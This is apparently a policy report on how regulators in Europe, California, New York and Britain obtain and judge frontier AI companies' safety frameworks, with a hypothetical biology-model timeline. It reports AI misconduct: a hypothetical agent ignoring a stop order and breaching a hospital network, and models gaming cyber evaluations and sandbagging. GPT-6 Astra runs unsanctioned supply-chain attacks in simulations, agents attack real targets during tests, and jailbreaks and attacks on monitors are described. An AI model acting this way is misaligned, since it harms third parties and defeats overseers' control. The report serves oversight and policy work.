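Each state receives its own reports, so three offices could get different accounts of the same model. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

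### Documents by agreement

UK AISI, CAISSI and the FMF still have no legal right to a company's documents, though the US position nearly changed in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary arrangement, CSIS reports. By then, CAISSI, still called CAISI, had added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

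These agreements may be less voluntary than they sound. In June, the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A company that needs the same government's permission to sell its model abroad has a strong reason to cooperate.

Federal officials also have one way to get documents without the company's consent. SB 53 allows California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the federal government, which could give them to CAISI. But this would happen only after an incident, and the state officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

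Review by agreement has one real advantage over review under the Code, which is that it can start earlier. A company can give UK AISI or CAISI a model weeks before release, while it can still fix the problems they find. The AI Office can count on receiving only the framework before release day.

### One model, month by month

Suppose the company in the biology example is based in California, earns $2 billion a year and has signed the Code. In 2027 it trains its first very large model, using 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the European and American thresholds. Three weeks after release, an AI agent running on the model ignores an order to stop, breaks into a hospital network in Lyon and disables equipment, injuring a patient.

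| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company approves the training plan, so it knows the model will cross the EU threshold | Nobody yet, but the two weeks for notification begin |
| 15 February | Last day to notify | European Commission: the notification |
| 1 March | The company approves its framework and starts training | Public: the framework, with any redactions |
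| 3 March | The model passes 10^25 operations | Nobody: the company has already notified the Commission |
| 8 March | Five business days after approval | AI Office: the unredacted framework |
| 30 April | Training ends and the main tests begin | UK AISI and CAISSI: the model and test results, if the company has agreed |
| 2 June | Release in Europe and the United States | AI Office: the Model Report. Public: the transparency report. New York's office: the disclosure statement, if the company has not yet filed it |
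| 23 June | The company discovers the incident | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours, if patients are still in imminent danger |
| 26 June | 72 hours after discovery | New York's office: an incident report |
| 28 June | Five days after discovery | AI Office: the initial incident report |
| 30 June | End of the quarter | California's and New York's offices: confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
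| 8 July | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services: an incident report |
| 26 July | The company is still investigating | AI Office: an intermediate report |
| 30 July | The company resolves the incident | Nobody yet, but the 60 days for the final report begin |
| 28 September | Last day for the final report | AI Office: the final incident report |
| 2 December | Six months after release | AI Office: an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |

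These are the latest dates on which the company can report. The AI Office should also receive an updated Model Report after the incident, but the Code's only deadline for it is "a reasonable amount of time". SB 53 covers critical safety incidents involving a company's models without limiting where they happen. The calendar assumes that New York's office would treat an accident in Lyon the same way.

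Crossing the thresholds triggers no new duties in this example. The Article 52 notification period begins once the company knows that it will reach the European threshold, and SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to use enough computing power. A regulator that waited for a model to pass 10^26 operations before acting would be about three weeks late.

The accident is serious enough to be reportable everywhere because it involved both a loss of control and an injury. If the agent had broken into the network without hurting anyone, the AI Office would still be entitled to a report by 28 June. California would probably not receive one unless the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that greatly raised the danger.

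The company might also weaken its framework shortly before release. If it made a material change on 24 May, the AI Office would have the new text and an explanation by 31 May, two days before the model came out. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish the change, so Californians might not see it until 23 June, the day of the accident. For the three weeks after release, anyone who compared the company's conduct with the framework on its website could be using the old version.

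### What a redacted framework leaves out

The AI Office sees the whole framework and the whole Model Report, except for anything in the report that national security law forbids the company to share. This exception could matter for American companies, because CAISI tests models for national security risks and may classify some of the results. The office might then receive less information about a model's most dangerous abilities than about its others.

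In Europe, the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require them to indicate where they have done so. In California, developers may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as they safely can, so readers at least know that something is missing. They must also keep the full text for five years.

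California's attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in an investigation or a lawsuit, but SB 53 gives no one in the state government routine access to it. UK AISI and CAISI see whichever version the company gives them.

How much a reviewer loses depends on what the company removes. Suppose the invented company's full framework contains both the 200-hour rule for its biology filter and a list of the topics the filter covers. Most outsiders don't need the list, and the company has a good reason to hide it, because an attacker could use it to look for topics the company forgot.

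The number of hours is more important. If the published version requires only that the filter withstand "extensive expert testing", a company that stops after 120 hours appears to have kept its word. The AI Office could identify the breach because the full version requires 200 hours. Readers of the public version could neither identify it nor argue that 200 hours was too few. Knowing the number probably wouldn't help an attacker much, though a company might still call it a trade secret.

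A company can avoid having to redact its framework by writing only "extensive expert testing" in the original. The AI Office's copy is then as vague as everyone else's. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. In the meantime, the AI Office has a partial remedy, because the Code obliges signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their tests and records of their key decisions, and to hand them over on request. It can ask, for example, how many hours the experts spent testing, even if the framework doesn't give a number.

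## Judging whether a framework is good enough

A reviewer who obtains the hypothetical biology company's full framework learns that its filter must withstand 200 hours of attacks by hired experts. Someone then has to decide whether 200 hours is enough, but there is no agreed way to do so. Researchers have tried grading frameworks against a rubric, scoring them on a long list of weighted criteria, and asking a panel of experts.

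### Rubrics, weighted scores and expert panels

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for judging frameworks when only four companies had published one. Graders give each criterion a grade from A to F, with 21 indicators to help them apply the criteria.

Only two of the seven criteria, credibility and robustness, strictly concern adequacy. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, and robustness is how well it allows for uncertainty. Three more concern adherence: how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to meet them, and whether the staff responsible have enough authority. The last two are transparency and outside scrutiny.

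A framework is more credible if there is a clear causal path from each of its parts to lower risk. The biology company would have to explain why a filter that survives 200 hours of expert attacks would also stop real attackers. Copying the rest of the industry would not be enough to earn an A grade. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until somebody had formally verified that it was safe.

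"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests that outside researchers grade frameworks in a survey, or in a Delphi study, where experts discuss their grades at a workshop and can then change them. An auditor with access to confidential papers and key staff could also use the rubric. The paper grades only five made-up frameworks, as an illustration. It warns that graders may find the grades hard to tell apart. A framework gets a C if the company's effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes" and a D if it is not commensurate, and sensible people could easily disagree about which applies.

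SaferAI uses narrower criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues score twelve frameworks on 65 points taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One point is whether the company says how much risk it will accept in each domain, for example as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a point it doesn't mention, 25% if it covers the point partly and 75% if it covers it well, and it scores lower for saying the company "may" do something than for saying it "will".

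The points are split equally among identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for instance) and governance. One researcher scored the first three, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every point would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

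The newest panel graded nine companies for the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in six areas. Its seven members were outside experts, mostly academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They worked from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and received this evidence in June 2026. Frameworks are one of the six areas and have four indicators. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

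Anthropic's framework got a B-, the highest grade, followed by OpenAI's with a C+ and Google DeepMind's with a C. Four of the nine companies had published no framework. Two of them, DeepSeek and Mistral, got an F. The other two, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. Apart from the lack of numerical thresholds, the experts' main complaint was weak oversight. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety.

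| | Rubric | Weighted scoring | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks graded | None so far, apart from invented samples | 12 | 5, plus four companies without one |
| Criteria for frameworks | 7, with 21 indicators | 65 | 4 |
| Who scores | Outside researchers or auditors | Four SaferAI researchers | Up to seven outside experts |
| Weights | None | Fixed by SaferAI | Each expert's own |
| Results | None | 8% to 34% | F to B- |

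The panel and SaferAI largely agree, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews would be, because the Future of Life Institute took its four indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence. They disagree about Meta, which SaferAI put one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind and the panel put behind it. SaferAI's study also predates some of the frameworks the panel read, although SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

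### How the weights change the verdict

Suppose SaferAI's four groups each get a single score, and a regulator sets a pass mark of 50%. The biology company's framework does well on analysis, because a reviewer can measure a doubling of the novices' success rate, and on treatment, because of the 200-hour rule. It is weaker on identifying risks, since it covers only biology and cyberattacks and includes no search for others. It does very poorly on governance, because the chief executive decides everything and the framework mentions outside advice only in passing.

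| Group | Score | Points with equal weights (25% each) | Points if safeguards matter most (15%, 35%, 35%, 15%) | Points if governance matters most (20%, 20%, 20%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 25% | 6.25 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Analysing risks | 75% | 18.75 | 26.25 | 15 |
| Treating risks | 75% | 18.75 | 26.25 | 15 |
| Governance | 10% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **46.25: fail** | **57.75: pass** | **39: fail** |

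All three sets of weights are defensible. An engineer might say that a good filter stops an attacker regardless of who approved it. A banking regulator would probably reply that the 200 hours are worth very little if the chief executive can waive the filter the night before a release. A competitor that scored 50% in every group would pass under any weights, ranking above this company in two of the columns and below it in the third.

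The same thing happens with SaferAI's real scores. If governance did not count and the other three groups counted equally, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. Google DeepMind would also overtake G42, which it trails by four points in the published total.

A regulator could partly avoid this problem by setting a minimum score for each group, though somebody would still have to choose the minimum. With a minimum of 25%, the biology company would fail on governance under any weights. This is probably a better design for safety, because an excellent filter doesn't make up for having nobody who can insist on using it.

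SaferAI publishes its weights and its reasons for each score, so anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the total. Readers can't do this with the Future of Life Institute's panel, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and the experts don't state their weights. Letter grades also make the results look more definite than they are. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the index's table and as a C+ in its text.

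### What a score cannot show

SaferAI reads only the frameworks and takes them at face value. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. A reader who scored only the text would have given xAI credit for the promise. Scoring only the text can also give too low a score to a company that tests its models carefully but has a short, vague framework.

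The panel looks at more evidence, including press reports and the survey, but it cannot verify what companies say about themselves either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) correctly notes that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

Another limit is that an F from the panel could mean either that a company has no framework or that it has one only the AI Office can read. Mistral, which got an F, has signed the Code of Practice, under which a company may have to give the AI Office a full framework without having to publish it.

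SaferAI measures whether a company has described a process, but largely not whether the process is any good. A framework that required two hours of attacks on its filter might score nearly as well as one that required 200. Small companies may also find generous promises easier to make. On 16 of the 65 points, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The leaders may be able to learn from these companies, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also suggests that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

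The scores are still useful. They show what is missing from a text, and they make it harder for a company to call something impractical when a competitor has already promised it. But a score of 34% is measured against an ideal borrowed from older industries, and it cannot be converted into a chance of disaster.

### Choices that look like measurements

Frameworks leave out some of the most important decisions about adequacy. Suppose 50 novices in the biology trial use the model and another 50 have only a search engine. In the model group, 12 complete the task, 15 give up because the model refuses to answer, and 23 fail for other reasons. In the search engine group, 8 complete the task.

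Under the same framework and with the same trial data, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. If they count as failures, the model raises the success rate from 16% to 24%, well short of the doubling that would trigger the safeguards. If they count as successes, assuming the model could have helped and a clever user would have persuaded it to, the rate is 54%, far over the threshold.

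OpenAI faced this choice with Astra and counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious option. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) accepts that the decision was defensible and that OpenAI disclosed it, but objects that OpenAI's report on the model never identifies it as a decision about which mistake is worse, so it reads like a technical detail. In the same report, OpenAI said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said that it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure that loss more precisely, but it would not determine how much loss is acceptable.

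The Code of Practice requires companies to justify their criteria for accepting risk, but it lets them decide how much justification is enough and requires none for many smaller choices. Martino Lena therefore proposes that the next version of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life that call for such judgments. The taxonomy could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each point, a company would record what it decided and on what principle. The AI Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could see which companies consistently differed from the rest and ask them why.

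A standard list would help most by sparing the AI Office from having to guess what to ask. The office can already ask a company how it counted refusals, but somebody there has to think of the question first, for every model and every test. A list would also make companies' answers comparable, which free-form reports seldom are.

The proposal has weaknesses too. Companies could fill in the list with phrases their lawyers have approved, and the list may leave out the most worrying choice because nobody thought of it. The office also couldn't use the taxonomy to decide which answers are acceptable. Martino Lena thinks it is too much to ask regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. That may be so, but a regulator that reviews companies' choices without ever objecting has not really judged whether their frameworks are adequate.

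### When a company loosens its framework

Scores are probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same framework. SaferAI found that two companies weakened theirs during its study. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and no longer promised outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while the next referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Neither company clearly explained the changes.

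Anthropic did explain its own, much larger change. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections that each level of capability would require, and implied that the company would stop developing or deploying its models if it could not put those protections in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company gave two main reasons for changing its policy. The first was that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who said that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The second reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive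 not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean a very expensive safeguard or even a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing protections but changed stronger ones, such as security that could keep a hostile state from stealing its models' weights, from its own promises into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. It also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

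Many critics saw this as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered companies' safety commitments worthless. In a later post, he added that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

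Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, and from the second version onwards Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest change was better than a promise it would not keep.

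That is a fair point, but Anthropic had more options than keeping the promise or dropping it. As Williams and Freund note, it could have required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability, or committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. It could also have pushed harder for regulation, the obvious remedy if the problem is that no company can stop alone. The argument about incentives is also a reason to oppose self-assessment in general, since someone else should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company is tempted to deny it.

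Version 3.0 moves only slightly towards that. An outsider reviews a Risk Report only if Anthropic itself judges that it has heavily redacted the report and that the model is capable enough to, for instance, replace large teams of top researchers in sensitive fields.

Grades are an awkward way to judge a change like this. Under the rubric, dropping the pause should lower the grade for credibility, but it could raise the grades for feasibility and compliance, because a weaker promise is easier to keep. The average of the seven grades might therefore change little. The panel sharply criticised the change, but Anthropic still came first for its framework and kept its overall grade of C+.

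A reviewer without legal power can compare versions of a framework, publish what was removed and ask why. This takes persistence. Anthropic, for example, provides marked-up comparisons for most versions of its policy but lists none for version 3.0, and it had issued four more versions by 8 July. The reviewer can lower a grade or advise customers and investors to be careful, but it cannot make the company restore the commitment.

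The AI Office could not have done much more in February, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August. Today it could demand Anthropic's analysis of the risk the company now accepts, and ask for corrective measures if that analysis fell short of the AI Act. It could not punish Anthropic simply for withdrawing a promise that the law never required.

The AI Office might be reviewing a different document from the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and SaferAI considered it less comprehensive. A company can therefore rewrite its best-known safety policy without changing the text that a regulator holds it to. Still, the AI Office can answer Anthropic's main argument by making the same demand of every company that sells a powerful model in Europe.

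### Who can give an official verdict

The AI Office is the only one of the four bodies that can now officially judge whether a framework is adequate. California's authorities can act against a company that breaks its framework, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to approve the framework first. New York's law is much the same, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check compliance. The Trump administration reportedly holds back some models, but those decisions are about individual models and involve no published test of a framework.

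UK AISI could judge much of whether a framework is adequate if ministers asked it to and companies handed over their full frameworks. Its staff's job includes attacking safeguards, so they should know better than most whether 200 hours is long enough to find the weaknesses in a filter. CAISI could do the same for the risks it tests, and the FMF has the knowledge too, though both are rather close to American industry.

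Congress could also create a new regulator to judge frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's experts will presumably keep grading frameworks regardless. A regulator could apply their criteria to the unredacted documents, much like the audits Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2024. They advised regulators to start practising early because the skill would take time to develop.

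## Testing models and safeguards: the UK AI Security Institute

Someone has to attack the biology company's filter to find out whether it works, preferably before the public gets the model, because nobody can tell from a framework alone. *Our 2025 year in review*, by UK AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

### How a test runs

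The institute needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each of which includes a commitment to work with the institute. The institute also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. No British law specifies how early a company must hand over a model or what the testers may do with it, so the company and the institute have to agree on both.

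Testers who want to measure what a model can do need it without safeguards such as refusals and filters. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, as they did in the biology trial. Testers usually depend on the developer to remove these safeguards.

The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as areas for testing. The institute doesn't publish results in every area for every model. In its publications index, *Updates on AISI's work*, the reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are about cyberattacks, while one on Claude Opus 4.5 is about misalignment.

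In the simplest capability tests, a model answers hundreds of questions and the answers are scored automatically. More demanding tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack with many steps. Both kinds can give misleading results. The AI Security Institute found that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so a tester with a small budget could place a model below a threshold that it would pass in the hands of a well-funded attacker. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are. It has also studied sandbagging, where a model looks weaker than it is because it hides its abilities during a test. Because of these problems, someone has to read the record of what the model did as well as the score.

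The institute's red team tests safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from a model while its protections are on. Its work on biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. In February 2026, the team described an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The team has also attacked the monitors that companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI agents.

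The institute then gives its findings to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses, and uses the findings when it briefs national security officials. The public may get two accounts of the testing, one from the developer in the model's system card and one from the institute, which can come out weeks later.

### Two models in one month

The institute had some of its best access to GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI judged to have met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It tested the model before public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of its monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can spot bad behaviour. The institute published a further report on 28 September, for which it had access to Astra with the cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, switched off. OpenAI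 had no legal duty to Britain to allow any of this.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same month without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had done so. Within a few weeks, the institute had received a copy of one leading model without its filters and had been given no access to another.

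### What the tests have found

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. It found that models' capabilities in cyber security, biology, chemistry and software engineering were growing rapidly, and that safeguards were improving. The institute's index listed no second edition as of late October 2026, but the institute has published newer results individually.

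In May 2026, the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that most of the latest models were well above even that trend. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year. A company that reviews its framework only once a year, the minimum under the EU's Code, could easily find that its models had outgrown the tests the framework refers to.

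The institute also compared closed models with models whose weights anyone can download. On cyber tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a framework uses filters to block a dangerous ability, defenders may therefore have only about half a year before the same ability is available without filters.

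The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) followed a run of incidents in which AI agents, told only to complete a cybersecurity test, attacked real targets outside it. The testers gave Astra a similar task but used other AI models to simulate everything it could reach, so it could do no real harm. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

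On 1 December, the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Most ranges contain a weakness that the designers planted for the model to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and its design had undergone a security review. Both Astra models solved it, again with their cyber safeguards off.

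The institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a routine cyber test in the summer. The agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It is now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring tests as they run. The government believes that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and the similar ones at companies. Evidently, a public body that tests dangerous models also needs some outside review.

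### What a test result tells a reviewer

Test results are most useful for checking a company's claim that a model is above or below a threshold. Zero Energy supports OpenAI's judgment that Astra had met the Critical threshold, because the models found their own way into a network that nobody had designed to be vulnerable. However, this was only one network, while the threshold involves many, and the result does not show whether OpenAI should have set the threshold lower.

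The 29.2% figure concerns Astra's alignment, which OpenAI had treated as the main safeguard. A reviewer who read only the framework and the system card might accept that, but the institute's result gives good reason to ask what happens when alignment fails, and whether the classifiers catch it. The testers chose scenarios that resembled past incidents and removed the filters meant to block attacks, so the figure does not show how often Astra would attack somebody in ordinary tasks. A model might also act differently if it detected that its surroundings were simulated.

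A reviewer learns more from a test that breaks a safeguard than from one that doesn't. If the institute got through the biology company's filter after 90 hours, the filter would fail the company's own 200-hour rule, and the company could not release the model without breaking its framework. If the filter survived, the reviewer could conclude much less. If attackers had the same chance of success in every hour, a filter that took them 200 hours to break on average would survive a 200-hour test more than a third of the time, and one that took 67 hours on average would still survive about one test in 20. Real attackers learn as they go, and later ones will be better, so a filter that passed in June may need another test in September.

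Testing the model cannot assess every part of a framework. The institute could repeat the trial with novices and find that the model raises their success rate by 80%, which is below the company's trigger of a doubling. But the trial cannot show whether an 80% increase is tolerable, or that the chief executive can waive the filter. A reviewer needs documents and interviews to find out about the waiver.

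### A mandate without powers

Narayan's statement of September 2026 gives the institute three purposes: to study scientifically what the most advanced models can do and what risks they pose, to help developers strengthen security and alignment before release, and to give the government independent evidence for its policies. His March answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), similarly describes the institute as working "with companies to assess and manage" risks. Neither account lists approving frameworks or releases among the institute's functions.

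The institute seems content with this. In October it set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It hopes the practices will later inform formal standards.

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Nobody in government has a statutory power to obtain a model or to restrict or halt its deployment, and nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the biology example, the company could release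 the model even though the institute had broken its filter.

### The promised bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make companies' testing agreements binding and move the institute to arm's length from ministers. Two years later, Britain still has no such law.

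The summer's incidents renewed discussion of AI regulation. In September 2026, a government spokesperson said ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament.

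Within days the government had tabled a new clause for that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause would work indirectly, so a developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. As Smith describes it, the government would hold the power, and the clause would not necessarily turn the institute into a regulator.

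*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in mid-November the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, put four principles for AI to a committee of MPs. One was independent verification by experts who might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham presented all four as the start of an international conversation, which Britain will lead when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

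Six days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that no one country could pass such a law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The two ministers' positions are compatible if verification is to come through an international agreement, but that would leave the institute dependent on goodwill for some time.

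### Does goodwill get better access than law?

The argument for voluntary testing is that companies show more to a body that cannot punish them, and there is decent evidence for it. Companies have given the institute unreleased models, switched off filters for it and let it attack their internal monitors. A law could require this access, but it would have to specify the kinds of access, and the useful kinds change every year. Beaumont attributes the cooperation to tests that are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. That is plausible, since a company would much rather have the institute find a jailbreak than a criminal.

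The institute's reliance on goodwill has not stopped it from publishing unwelcome results either, as the Astra report shows. It also wrote to Burnham in November that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". But outsiders can't know whether it has softened or held back other findings to protect its access. A general warning about the industry is also easier to publish than a statement that a named company broke a commitment.

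The case against relying on the institute is that a company or its government can stop cooperating at any time. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 about two weeks before the request became public.

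The White House reversed its position after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again give Britain early access without trouble from the Trump administration. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models. A company could easily release a model in 17 days, however. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted and should develop other work, such as helping private testing firms to become trusted providers.

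It is less clear that a British law would have helped. An American company that faced a British order to share a model and an American request to withhold it might simply have kept the model out of Britain. Reynolds raises this worry, and Smith supports it with research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain has no general AI law, so other causes must account for much of its 7%. The difference of four percentage points is a better guide to how many releases the EU's stricter rules might delay or prevent, though it too may have several causes.

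A legal power would be more useful against a company that was merely reluctant. Anthropic could not have skipped the institute with Mythos 5.1 if British law had made a test a condition of selling the model in Britain. The law could let companies and the institute agree on the details of access, and apply only when a company offered no access. Most companies already cooperate, so they would then have little reason to treat the institute differently.

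### Should the tester also be the regulator?

If Parliament does create such powers, the best reason to give them to the institute is that it has the experts. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A new AI regulator without its own testers could have similar trouble enforcing the law, and it would have to compete for staff with both the institute and the companies.

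There are good reasons to keep testing and enforcement separate, though. An engineer who suspects that a filter has a weak spot can now tell the institute where to look. If the institute could fine the company for what it found, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve that conversation first.

The institute would also be judging its own advice. It has held a conference to speed up the design of safety frameworks, published principles for evaluating safeguards, and written templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A company that followed this advice and still caused an accident could reasonably say that it had done what the regulator recommended. The institute has also lost control of an agent in a test itself, so it might find it awkward to penalise a company for doing the same.

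The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what level of risk is acceptable, drawing on expert research. Its report suggests a division in which the institute would test models, while a regulator would demand a model if a company refused to provide it and decide what should follow from the results.

Deciding what the institute must tell the regulator is difficult, because companies have little more reason to be candid with a separate body if it reports everything, yet they can ignore serious findings, as they can today, if it keeps them private. A reasonable compromise would be for the institute to report only severe weaknesses that a company has failed to fix by an agreed date, and always before release. The biology company could then show the institute its filter's weak spots without risking a fine, as long as it fixed them before selling the model. Companies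 would lose some privacy, but OpenAI already lets the institute test its models knowing that the results may become public.

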